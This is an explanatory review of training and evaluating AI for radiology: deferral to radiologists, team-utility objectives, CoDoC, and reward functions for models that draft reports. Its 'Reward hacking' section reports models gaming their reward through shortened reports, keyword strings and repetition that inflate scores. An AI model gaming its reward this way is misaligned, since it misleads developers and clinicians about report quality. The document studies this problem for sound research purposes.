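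Reading time is a small part of k. At 62 seconds each, 77 false alerts take 80 minutes, which seems a short time to spend finding one more brain bleed. Unnecessary tests can add much more to k. If radiologists reacted like the trainees in Munich, with 0.4 additional tests per false alert, there would be about 31 unnecessary tests per 1,000 scans, whereas there would be none if they reacted like the neuroradiologists. A hospital where trainees act on alerts without a senior check should therefore use a higher k than one where specialists read every scan.

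Alert fatigue would make false alerts more harmful, because each one would also make radiologists slightly less likely to accept true alerts. In the example, if acceptance fell from 50% to 40%, radiologists would miss a fifth of the extra bleeds that the software helps them find. These studies don't show how many false alerts it takes to cause such a fall.

If false alerts do serious harm, that is a reason to raise the alert threshold. But a higher threshold leaves more disease unmarked, and this matters more if radiologists look less carefully at scans without an alert. A hospital could measure d by hiding the software's output on a random sample of scans and having experts later check what radiologists missed with and without it. The sample would have to be large, because 1,000 head scans contain only about seven bleeds that this software would leave unmarked.

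## Training a model for the joint accuracy of model and radiologist

A developer who knows where radiologists tend to go wrong can train a model to be strong in those places, even if it becomes less accurate elsewhere. The aim is complementarity, in which the pair makes fewer errors than either the radiologist or the model would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

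loss of the pair < min(loss of the human, loss of the model).

It is easier for a radiologist and a model together to outperform the unaided radiologist than to outperform whichever of the two is more accurate alone. If a radiologist is right on 80% of cases, a model on 90% and the two together on 86%, the model has helped the radiologist, but more patients would get the right answer from the model alone.

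### A less accurate model as the better partner

Suppose a hospital sees two equally common types of case and can choose between two models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Model A | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Model B | 75 | 97 | 86 |
| Radiologist and A, each type to whoever is better | 95 | 88 | 91.5 |
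| Radiologist and B, each type to whoever is better | 95 | 97 | 96 |

Model B works better with the radiologist, even though A is more accurate on its own, because B does well on the cases the radiologist gets wrong. B's weakness on type 1 does no harm as long as those cases go to the radiologist.

The gain depends on telling the case types apart. If one case in ten of each type is misrouted, joint accuracy drops to about 94% with model B and about 90% with model A. If more than about a third of cases are misrouted, the radiologist and model B together are less accurate than model A alone.

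Even perfect sorting by type leaves some avoidable errors, because the radiologist would have been right on some of the type 2 cases that B gets wrong. If the radiologist and B make their errors independently, both are wrong on only about 1.1% of cases, so someone who always knew whose answer to trust would be right on about 98.9%. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that no rule for choosing between two answers can beat this case-by-case limit. Compromising between two probabilities doesn't beat it either. If a patient has the disease and the radiologist puts the risk at 60% and the model at 80%, no figure in between is better than 80%. A compromise between two measurements can be better than both, as when a nodule is 10 mm wide and the measurements are 8 mm and 12 mm.

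### Team utility

One way to train for the pair is to score its final decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume that a person either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs an additional λ in time and effort. If the person is right with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is at least

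a − λ/(1 + β).

With a perfect human, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the person ignores the model, so its accuracy there has no effect on the result. The training objective, called team utility, is therefore

(1 + β)p − β above the threshold, and (1 + β)a − β − λ below it,

where p is the probability the model gives to the true answer. A model can raise this number by becoming more accurate on cases where people will accept its answer, at the expense of cases they will solve themselves.

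Bansal and colleagues compared this objective with the ordinary log loss on two artificial datasets and four real ones, including hospital records for predicting deaths, using two kinds of model on each. Expected team utility, calculated from the formula, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But utility measured from the payoffs of the actual decisions rose in only three, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight on real data. For the simpler model of hospital deaths, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the utility of the decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Expected utility under the formula increases when the model becomes more confident in a correct answer, even if the decision stays the same.

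On one set of credit records, training made the simpler model's predictions uncertain for everyone. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 48%, but expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.5, the same as for a human working without any model. The gains also tended to shrink as the penalty for errors grew, and for predictions of hospital deaths they disappeared when the penalty for an error was five times the reward for a correct decision. That is a poor sign for radiology, where missing a cancer can do great harm. No people took part in these tests, and the researchers assumed that people follow the acceptance rule.

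### Learning to defer

The model can also decide which cases to hand over. In learning to defer, a classifier h makes a diagnosis and a second function, the rejector r, decides whether the classifier's answer counts (r = 0) or the case goes to a human expert (r = 1). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train both on the errors of whoever decides. With a cost c for each deferral, the loss is the average over all cases of

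(1 − r(x)) × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × (1[m ≠ y] + c),

where x is the image, y the true diagnosis, m the expert's diagnosis, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to defer if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by at least c. In the two-model example, deferring type 1 cases avoids 20 errors per 100 with model B and only 7 with model A. If a radiologist's reading costs a tenth as much as an error, the hospital should defer these cases with B but not with A.

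As with net benefit, a developer can't train on this loss directly, because small changes in the parameters usually leave it the same. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer and use a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one:

−log s(y) − 1[m = y] × log s(defer).

The scores s are positive and add up to 1 over all the diagnoses and "defer". If the expert was wrong on a training image, only the first term remains, and the model learns the diagnosis as usual. If the expert was right, training also rewards the model for deferring. Suppose the more likely diagnosis has a probability of 75% and the expert is right on 95% of such images. The ideal scores are then 0.75/1.95 = 0.38 for that diagnosis and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49 for deferring, so the model defers.

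Minimising the surrogate leads to the best rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but it may not with a restricted family of models, even if that family contains a classifier and rejector that together make no errors. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for losses that work in both situations, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends this work to several experts.

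The data are a bigger obstacle in radiology. Each training image needs a true diagnosis and a human decision that could have been wrong. If the label comes from the radiologist's own report, m always equals y, and the model learns that the radiologist never makes a mistake. The true diagnosis has to come from another source, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of other experts. Human errors on serious disease are also scarce. If 8 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and a reader misses a quarter of the cancers, 1,000 mammograms provide only two missed cancers.

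Joint training helps most if the model is too simple to do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. If the expert already handles the larger group perfectly, joint training can fit the classifier to the smaller one. But they also show that, without such limits on the classifier, the best classifier for the pair is the same as the best classifier working alone. A flexible network with enough data might score 88% on type 1 and 97% on type 2, which would remove the need to choose between A and B. Training on net benefit similarly helped only the simplest models.

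### CoDoC and fixed models

Hospitals usually buy a finished model that they can't retrain. CoDoC, a method from Google researchers, leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to defer to the clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and a later version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2023. CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, using a weight that sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. It defers at the scores where the clinician does better.

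When the data contain few cancers, many score ranges can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates so that a single case has less influence on the boundaries. In a small American dataset, smoothing worked better on new patients than searching directly for the best range. With large datasets, the two approaches gave nearly the same results.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent. Where they tested more than one setting for mammograms, the table shows the one that favours specificity.

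| Test | Readers alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, deferral to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| British mammograms, deferral to the usual double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, first dataset | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, second dataset | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
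| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

In the second row, CoDoC beat both the readers and the model on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Another setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% and lowered specificity by one percentage point. Among the 25,856 women in this test, 414 of whom had cancer, this meant about 18 more false positives for each extra cancer found. The second American result is less certain because the test included only about 30 cancers.

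For two of the five tuberculosis products, including manufacturer 5's, CoDoC brought no significant improvement over the model alone. The researchers then made the test easier for the method by allowing up to ten separate score ranges and letting it learn from the test cases themselves, but it still could gain almost nothing for these two products. Their scores didn't indicate which X-rays the radiologists would read better. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

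CoDoC can't turn model A into model B, so in the two-model example it could reach at most 91.5% with A. It might not reach even that, because it uses only the score to decide which cases to defer. If A gives the same range of scores to both types of case, CoDoC can't separate them.

All the clinicians' decisions in the CoDoC tests came from past readings, so no clinician read a case because CoDoC had deferred it. Google DeepMind (2023) described the tests as "hypothetical medical settings". Radiologists who know that a model has already removed the easy cases may read the rest differently.

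### Simulated and real readers in recent work

Much of the newer research doesn't use real human decisions. In *DeCoDe*, He, Zou and colleagues (2025) train a system that chooses between the AI, a human and both together. They simulate the human by replacing a share of the correct labels with wrong ones, which they describe as common practice in the field.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness between groups of patients to the objective. Its system, PecMan, has a separate classifier for each group, such as younger and older women. A gating network uses the image to choose which classifiers to use and whether to ask a clinician, so PecMan doesn't need to know the patient's group. The researchers measured AUC, averaged over different shares of cases handled by AI alone. PecMan averaged 92.9% on mammograms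 and 93.0% on one collection of chest X-rays, compared with 92.1% and 91.2% for LECODU, an earlier system that combines deferral with joint decisions. With a penalty for differences between groups, PecMan's figures were 89.7% and 92.2%, compared with 88.6% and 91.0% for LECODU.

The clinicians in this test were simulated too, and their errors were random. On chest X-rays they were right 95% of the time, however hard the image was. A real radiologist and a model may miss the same faint tumour, so combining their answers would help less than it does when errors are random.

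Radiologists may also stop following the advice of a model that specialises in the cases they are weak on. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people keep their own answer when they feel confident, and that when they don't, they follow the AI less often the more it has contradicted them on cases they felt sure about. The researchers therefore train two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to be accurate where they aren't, and show the advice of whichever model is more confident.

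The experiments used photographs of dogs and everyday objects, with decisions simulated from real people's answers and confidence. People alone were right on 65.1% of the photographs. A team of a person and an ordinary model was right on 69.1%, compared with 70.9% when a single model was trained for the team and 75.1% with the two-model system. But the two-model system alone was right on 82.6%, so adding the human made the result worse. The single model trained for the team was right on only 65.0% alone, so that team achieved complementarity, meaning it was more accurate than either the person or the model alone. In a hospital, a model trained to agree with confident radiologists would also agree with their confident mistakes, which are the cases where a second opinion could help the patient.

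*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays by 159 radiologists from the experiments of Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. "Impressionable" means that a reader's judgment depends on how the system presents its advice. For each X-ray, the system predicts the result of using the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, and it chooses the best option after subtracting the cost of a reading. The system doesn't need retraining if that cost changes.

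The score is 1 minus the distance between the reported probability and the truth, so a reported risk of 80% scores 0.8 if the patient has the finding. The table shows the average score after costs on the 65 test X-rays. In the fourth column, the figures for a cost of 0.05 are the score minus that cost.

| Finding | Cost of a reading | System's choice for each X-ray | Radiologist with AI for all | AI alone for all |
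|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0 | 0.795 | 0.771 | 0.697 |
| | 0.02 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| | 0.05 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.697 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality (heart or central chest) | 0 | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| | 0.02 | 0.767 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| | 0.05 | 0.768 | 0.693 | 0.768 |

Gao and colleagues report that their system beat the best single option for both findings together by an average of 0.025, 0.028 and 0.010 at these three costs. Much of this gain comes from treating the two findings differently. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the system did no better than using the AI alone for every X-ray. Choosing case by case helped only for airspace opacity, by 0.024 when readings had no cost and by 0.012 at a cost of 0.02. With so few test X-rays, gains this small could be due to chance. The study's other two experiments, one on judging art and sarcasm and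 the other on estimating house prices, rely partly on simulated people.

### Readers who change or leave

Training a model for its joint accuracy with a radiologist assumes that the developer can predict how radiologists behave, that their behaviour will not change, and that it is the same from one radiologist to another.

Training for team utility requires a model of how radiologists respond to advice, and they don't follow the simple acceptance rule. In the experiments on automation bias they sometimes followed wrong advice, and in other experiments they gave good advice too little weight. Deferral is easier to train for, because the radiologist reads the deferred case without advice and the developer only has to predict ordinary accuracy. Records from software already in use could help with prediction. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) analysed a chest X-ray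 tool with which radiologists disagreed 6.5% of the time. It estimated that predicting these disagreements could reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, even with a second reading for 5% of disagreements on urgent findings. However, a disagreement doesn't show who was right, so such records can't replace true diagnoses.

Radiologists' behaviour probably changes over time. In the American study of lung clot software, radiologists rejected far fewer alerts in the second year than in the first. Bansal and colleagues also expect people's ideas about a model to change as they learn more about it, and to differ from person to person.

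Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC separately on British readers whose decisions it had not learned from. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. But these readers all worked in one national screening programme, so the results may not hold for trainees in an emergency department.

A model tuned to one reader's weaknesses could therefore be a poor match for the next reader. Suppose the radiologist in the two-model example leaves, and the successor is right on 70% of type 1 cases and 95% of type 2. If the hospital keeps sending type 1 cases to the radiologist, joint accuracy falls from 96% to 83.5% with B, the specialised model, and from 91.5% to 79% with A. Updating the deferral rule restores 91.5% with A. With B, the hospital can reach at most 86%, by letting B decide every case, because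 B is now more accurate than the radiologist on both types.

One option is to keep the model general and adapt only the deferral rule, as CoDoC does. That gives up the improvement from 91.5% to 96%, but a hospital can update the rule with little data. Dvijotham and colleagues report that 40 cases from a new American site were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the model and the clinicians there. A sample that small provides little evidence about rare diseases, so the hospital would have to keep checking the rule.

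A developer could also train the model to specialise in catching errors that most radiologists make, such as missing faint fractures, because these errors are less likely to disappear when one person leaves. A third option is to keep learning after deployment. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites methods for missing expert decisions and for conditions that change over time. In radiology, such methods can learn from a case only once the true diagnosis is known, so if that takes a year, the deferral rule is always adapting to the radiologists of a year ago.

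### Complementarity as a measure

Ferrario and colleagues make four criticisms of complementarity as a standard for judging such systems. It has little theory to explain how two judgments should combine. It is known only afterwards, so it can't help a radiologist decide whether to trust the model or their own judgment about the current patient. It compares the pair's accuracy only with that of each member alone, so a pair that is right 60% of the time passes if its members are right 55% and 58% of the time. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or what it takes to achieve it. They propose treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about, for example, fairness and stability after updates.

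The criticism about timing applies to every measure of accuracy, and deferral partly answers it by estimating in advance whether the model or the radiologist is more likely to be right. The objections about relative accuracy and cost are more serious. A pair that is right on 95% of cases fails the test if the model alone is right on 96%. But a hospital that isn't allowed to use the model alone would still be much better off with the pair than with a radiologist who is right on 85%.

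Counting the correct answers a pair gains and the readings this takes is more useful than only checking whether the pair achieves complementarity. In the two-model example, the best option without a radiologist is model A, with 88 correct answers per 100 cases. Having a radiologist read the 50 type 1 cases raises this to 91.5, or about 14 readings for each additional correct answer. Pairing the radiologist with model B instead gives 96, or about six readings for each correct answer beyond A's 88. Both pairs achieve complementarity, but a hospital short of radiologists might find only the second worth the time.

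## Rewards for models that draft radiology reports

A hospital short of radiologists can also have a model write a first draft of every report, which a radiologist then corrects and signs. The training objective is harder to choose than for an alert because a draft contains many statements. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next word in past reports. The loss is the sum of −log p over all the words, where p is the probability the model gave to the word the radiologist wrote. Every word counts equally, although stock phrases far outnumber the words that name a disease. Developers therefore add a reinforcement learning stage that scores whole drafts.

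### How the reward changes the model

The common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each image, the model writes several drafts, typically four to eight, by picking words at random according to its own probabilities. A program compares each draft with the radiologist's original report, called the reference, and gives it a reward R. The training procedure then calculates how far each draft lies above or below the average for that image:

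advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four drafts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the words of the last draft more likely and those of the first less likely. A cap limits how much one update changes the model, and the model incurs a penalty for moving far from its starting point. If all the drafts for an image earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

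The reward is the only measure of quality in this procedure, so the scoring rule is the training objective. If the rule doesn't include urgency, training won't optimise for it.

### Four scores and two wrong drafts

Suppose the reference report reads "There is a small left pneumothorax and no pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). One draft reads "There is no left pneumothorax and no pleural effusion", and another reads "There is a small right pneumothorax and no pleural effusion". Either mistake could harm the patient. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main scores that developers use to compare such drafts with a reference.

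BLEU measures overlap in wording between a draft and a reference report. BLEU-4 calculates the shares of the draft's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the reference.

CheXbert F1 measures how well the labels of a draft report agree with those of a reference report. The CheXbert program converts each report into 14 labels, such as pneumothorax or fracture. F1 combines the precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) of the draft's labels, treating the reference's labels as the truth.

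RadGraph F1 compares entities (body parts and observations) and whether each observation is present or absent. Stricter versions also compare the relations between entities.

GREEN uses a language model as a judge. The judge lists the findings on which the two reports match and the clinically significant errors, and the score is

matches / (matches + significant errors).

| Draft | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
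|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the pneumothorax | 0.59 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Puts it on the wrong side | 0.66 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

The RadGraph figures are a hand count of entities, without relations, and the GREEN figures assume that the judge finds one match and one significant error in each draft. Word overlap is almost the same for the two mistakes, and a draft that could lead a doctor to put a chest drain on the wrong side gets a perfect label score.

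A longer report can score well despite a worse mistake. Suppose the reference report describes a tension pneumothorax (trapped air under pressure, which can kill quickly), a moderate effusion, a lung nodule and a correctly placed pacemaker, in sentences of equal length. A draft that copies everything except the pneumothorax would have a CheXbert F1 of 0.86, a GREEN score of 0.75 and a BLEU-4 of about 0.7, the same scores as a draft that omits only the nodule.

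### Reward hacking

A model can also raise its reward without writing better reports, which is called reward hacking. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model, RadVLM, with several rewards (*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, December 2025). Each run used about 154,000 pairs of images and instructions, with eight drafts per image. The table compares three of the rewards. GLEU is related to BLEU, and RadCliQ combines several scores, including word overlap, label similarity and RadGraph F1. All scores are out of 100.

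| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |

Using RadGraph F1 as the reward improved only RadGraph F1. The reports shrank to less than half their length, and agreement on diseases fell by 15 points. RadGraph F1 rose much more under the other two rewards, perhaps partly because the version used as the reward was stricter than the one in the results.

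RadGraph F1 can also score a string of keywords above a readable, accurate report. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (July 2026) compared two such drafts for a normal X-ray. The keywords, which included "heart size heart size normal normal normal", scored 0.750 on RadGraph F1, and the readable report scored 0.500. BLEU ranked the two correctly, giving the keywords 0.029 and the report 0.167.

The reward permits output like this string, but models do not always learn to produce it. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on RadGraph F1, its label F1 rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480. Their penalty for drifting from the starting model was about ten times as strong as the one Gundersen and colleagues used, which may have kept the reports close to ordinary prose.

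GREEN fails in the opposite direction, by rewarding repetition. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, CheXalign, in which GREEN rewarded reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition. Under GREEN's formula, a draft with four matches and one significant error scores 0.80. If the draft repeats its correct statements and the judge counts them again, it has eight matches and scores 0.89, even though the error remains.

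### The dispute over BLEU

Radiology researchers often dismiss BLEU because it measures wording rather than medical accuracy. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it is a useful reward. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, concluded that mixing BLEU into the reward from the start makes the model sacrifice accuracy for style. Guo and colleagues got more accurate reports using BLEU-4 as the reward than using RadGraph F1. Both studies used MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital, but their experiments differed in most other ways.

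| | Guo and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Help from a disease classifier | Its predicted labels are in the prompt | None |
| Drafts per image | 4 | 8 |
| Rewards compared | BLEU-4 alone; RadGraph F1 alone | Label F1 alone; with BLEU-2 from the start; with BLEU-2 added later |
| Label F1 after training | 0.506; 0.480 | 0.514; 0.510; 0.516 |
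| Label F1 as the only reward | Training collapsed | Training worked |

The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Guo and colleagues showed that BLEU-4 beat one particular clinical score, while Lu and colleagues tested whether BLEU-2, which uses only single words and word pairs, adds anything to a different clinical score. The apparent harm from early mixing is only 0.004, too small to be conclusive without repeated runs. Adding BLEU-2 later had a much clearer benefit, raising BLEU-4 from 0.046 with label F1 alone to 0.097. The two studies' label F1 scores aren't comparable because the studies used different labelling programs.

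It is less clear why label F1 worked as a reward in one study and not the other. Guo and colleagues attribute its failure in their study to large swings in the score between drafts, and an average over four drafts is noisier than one over eight. Lu and colleagues also selected images on which the model's drafts disagreed about the diagnosis, which reduced the share of images whose drafts all earned the same reward from 35.5% to 16.9%. But their training also worked without this selection, so it can't be the whole explanation.

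Other experiments suggest that word overlap is a better reward than its reputation implies. As a reward, GLEU raised CheXbert F1 almost as much as RadCliQ did. In *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a label F1 of 0.459 when they rewarded text scores alone and 0.571 when they included label precision and recall from the start. BLEU-4 also rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.159, so rewarding label accuracy did not reduce word overlap there.

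Xu and colleagues' data offer a likely explanation. Radiologists marked the errors in 624 drafts, three for each of 208 reference texts. Across all drafts, BLEU had no significant relation to the number of significant errors, but among drafts for the same patient, those with higher BLEU tended to have fewer. GRPO compares only drafts for the same image, so a score that is useless for comparing models across patients can still move training in roughly the right direction.

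BLEU works as a reward mainly because a draft that shares more phrases with the reference report usually shares more of its findings. However, it does not reflect that a pneumothorax matters more than a pacemaker.

### Weighting errors by severity

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for urgency. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and weights each one, using rules that the researchers wrote with chest radiologists. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for a non-urgent one that changes the patient's care, 0.25 for one that needs no action, and 0 for one that is expected or harmless. The patient's age and the reason for the scan can change the weight. For example, calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

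The judge then matches the findings. A correct match earns its full weight w. If it contains errors that could change treatment, such as the wrong side, it earns w × w/(w + e), where e is 0.5 for each such error. The score is

(credit for matches − weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's findings.

A draft that calls everything normal scores 0 if the patient has any finding with nonzero weight, and 1 if the patient has none. A further formula keeps negative scores above −1. If the small pneumothorax in the example counts as urgent, the draft that puts it on the wrong side scores 0.67 and the draft that denies it scores 0.

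RadMatch, developed mainly at the Paris company Raidium, compares reports in steps. A language model first lists the findings in each report, including normal ones, and assigns each to one of four tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine. A normal finding can be critical if it answers the doctor's question, as "no pulmonary embolism" does on a scan for suspected embolism. The model next matches findings that concern the same organ and abnormality. Fixed rules and the language model then grade each match on ten attributes, including side, size and certainty. The main result is the number of significant errors, which are errors in any tier except routine. RadMatch stores a record of each error so that a radiologist can check it.

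The table applies both scores to the report with four findings. The GREEN column assumes that the judge considers a missing pacemaker insignificant.

| Draft leaves out | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch: significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension pneumothorax | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Nodule | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Pacemaker | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

CRIMSON is the only one of these scores that ranks the three omissions by urgency, but it counts a missed tension pneumothorax only as much as two missed nodules. RadMatch's headline count gives the pneumothorax and the nodule equal weight, although it records the tiers separately.

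*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) puts severity directly into the reward. It scores the Impression, the closing section in which a radiologist states the conclusions. Each condition has a weight w, which is larger for dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax. A draft gains w for correctly mentioning the condition and loses w for missing or inventing it. A draft earns a separate reward of 1 if its Impression names no condition that is missing from the detailed findings. An empty Impression would also earn this second reward, so the second reward needs to be used alongside the first.

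On MIMIC-CXR, the severity reward raised label F1 from 0.368 to 0.394. But F1 counts every label equally, so this result doesn't show whether the model missed fewer dangerous conditions. A better test would report recall separately for pneumothorax and other urgent findings.

### How sure a draft should be

Severity weights determine how much each finding counts, but a drafting model also needs a threshold for how probable each finding must be before the draft mentions it. The rule for alert thresholds applies here too. A draft should mention a finding if its probability exceeds t, where t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false mention divided by the benefit of a correct one.

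In Du and colleagues' reward, a model gains 2w by mentioning a condition that is present instead of missing it, and loses w by inventing one. The ratio of loss to gain is one half, so the threshold t is 33%. The weight w cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a pneumothorax as for a minor condition. If a developer used RadMatch's error count as the reward, a missed finding and an invented one would each add one error, so t would be 50%.

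A model trained on CRIMSON would need to be even more certain before mentioning a finding. Suppose an X-ray is normal apart from a possible urgent finding. If the finding is real, mentioning it raises the score from 0 to 1. If it isn't, mentioning it lowers the score from 1 to −0.5. Mentioning the finding therefore raises the expected score only if the probability that it is real exceeds 1.5/2.5, or 60%. For a finding that needs no action, the threshold is about 55%, so the model would have to be surer of the more dangerous finding. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON to evaluate reports, and this difference does less harm in evaluation than it would in training.

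The threshold for mentioning a tension pneumothorax should be far below any of these figures, because a false mention mostly just makes the radiologist look again. Setting separate penalties for missing and inventing each finding would fix this. If the penalty for missing a tension pneumothorax is 19 times the penalty for inventing one, the threshold falls to 5%. The draft could then say "possible pneumothorax", but the score has to allow for such wording. RadMatch counts any hedge on a critical finding as an error, even though a hedge would alert the radiologist to something the draft might otherwise omit.

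Chen and colleagues let the user adjust the balance after training. Their clinical reward is

λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall.

During training, λ is chosen at random between 0 and 1 for each example and fed into the network, which learns to write differently for each value. A hospital can then lower λ to get drafts that mention more findings, without retraining the model. F1 was highest at a λ of 0.3, where precision was 0.505 and recall 0.656. However, one setting controls all 14 labels, so lowering λ to catch more pneumothoraces also produces more false mentions of old fractures.

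GRPO can cancel out severity weights. Suppose a pneumothorax has a weight of 4 and a fracture a weight of 1, and the model mentions each in half of its drafts. With Du and colleagues' severity reward alone, drafts earn 4 or −4 for a patient with a pneumothorax and 1 or −1 for a patient with a fracture. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages 1 and −1 for both patients, so training treats the two findings as equally important. The weights matter only when an image has several findings and its drafts get different ones right. Subtracting the mean without dividing would preserve the difference between patients, though it could make training less stable.

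### What agreement with radiologists proves

Researchers usually validate a score by checking whether it ranks drafts as radiologists do. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, the share of draft pairs that the score and the radiologists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs. The table compares four test sets, with signs set so that higher is better.

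| Test set | Drafts | Radiologists | Results (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, chest X-ray | 200 old reports that resemble 50 references | 6 | CRIMSON 0.61–0.71 (significant errors); RadMatch 0.79 (all errors) |
| RadEvalExpert, chest X-ray | 624 written by three models | Number not given | GREEN 0.18; RadMatch 0.52 (significant errors) |
| RadPref, chest X-ray | 200 for 100 references | 3 | RadMatch 0.63; best earlier score 0.53 (significant errors) |
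| MetricEval-BodyCT, chest and abdomen | 300 with planted errors | 2 per draft, from a pool of 4 | RadMatch 0.45; CRIMSON 0.35 (significant errors) |

Agreement depends heavily on which drafts are scored. Baharoon and colleagues report that GREEN had a τ of 0.62 to 0.70 on ReXVal, but only 0.18 on drafts that models had written. The ReXVal drafts are reports on other patients, so many of their errors may be easier to spot.

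Radiologists also disagree with one another. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the six ReXVal radiologists on each type of error and found that the average correlation between two radiologists' counts of significant errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. Li and colleagues conclude that matching these counts is not enough to show that a score is clinically reliable. Their objection is weaker for total errors, for which Corbière and colleagues cite a τ of 0.81 between experts on ReXVal. In Corbière and colleagues' own CT test, the τ between experts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a draft contained but much less on which ones mattered, and a severity-weighted reward depends on judging which errors matter.

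Weighting errors by severity improved CRIMSON's agreement on ReXVal only a little, from a τ of 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. GREEN's unweighted count reached 0.71–0.80. Baharoon and colleagues also built a test of 30 difficult comparisons on which three radiologists agreed. CRIMSON got all 30 right and GREEN, the next best, got 10. But the test's categories, such as sensitivity to the patient's age and indifference to normal findings, closely follow CRIMSON's design rules, so a perfect result mainly confirms that CRIMSON works as intended.

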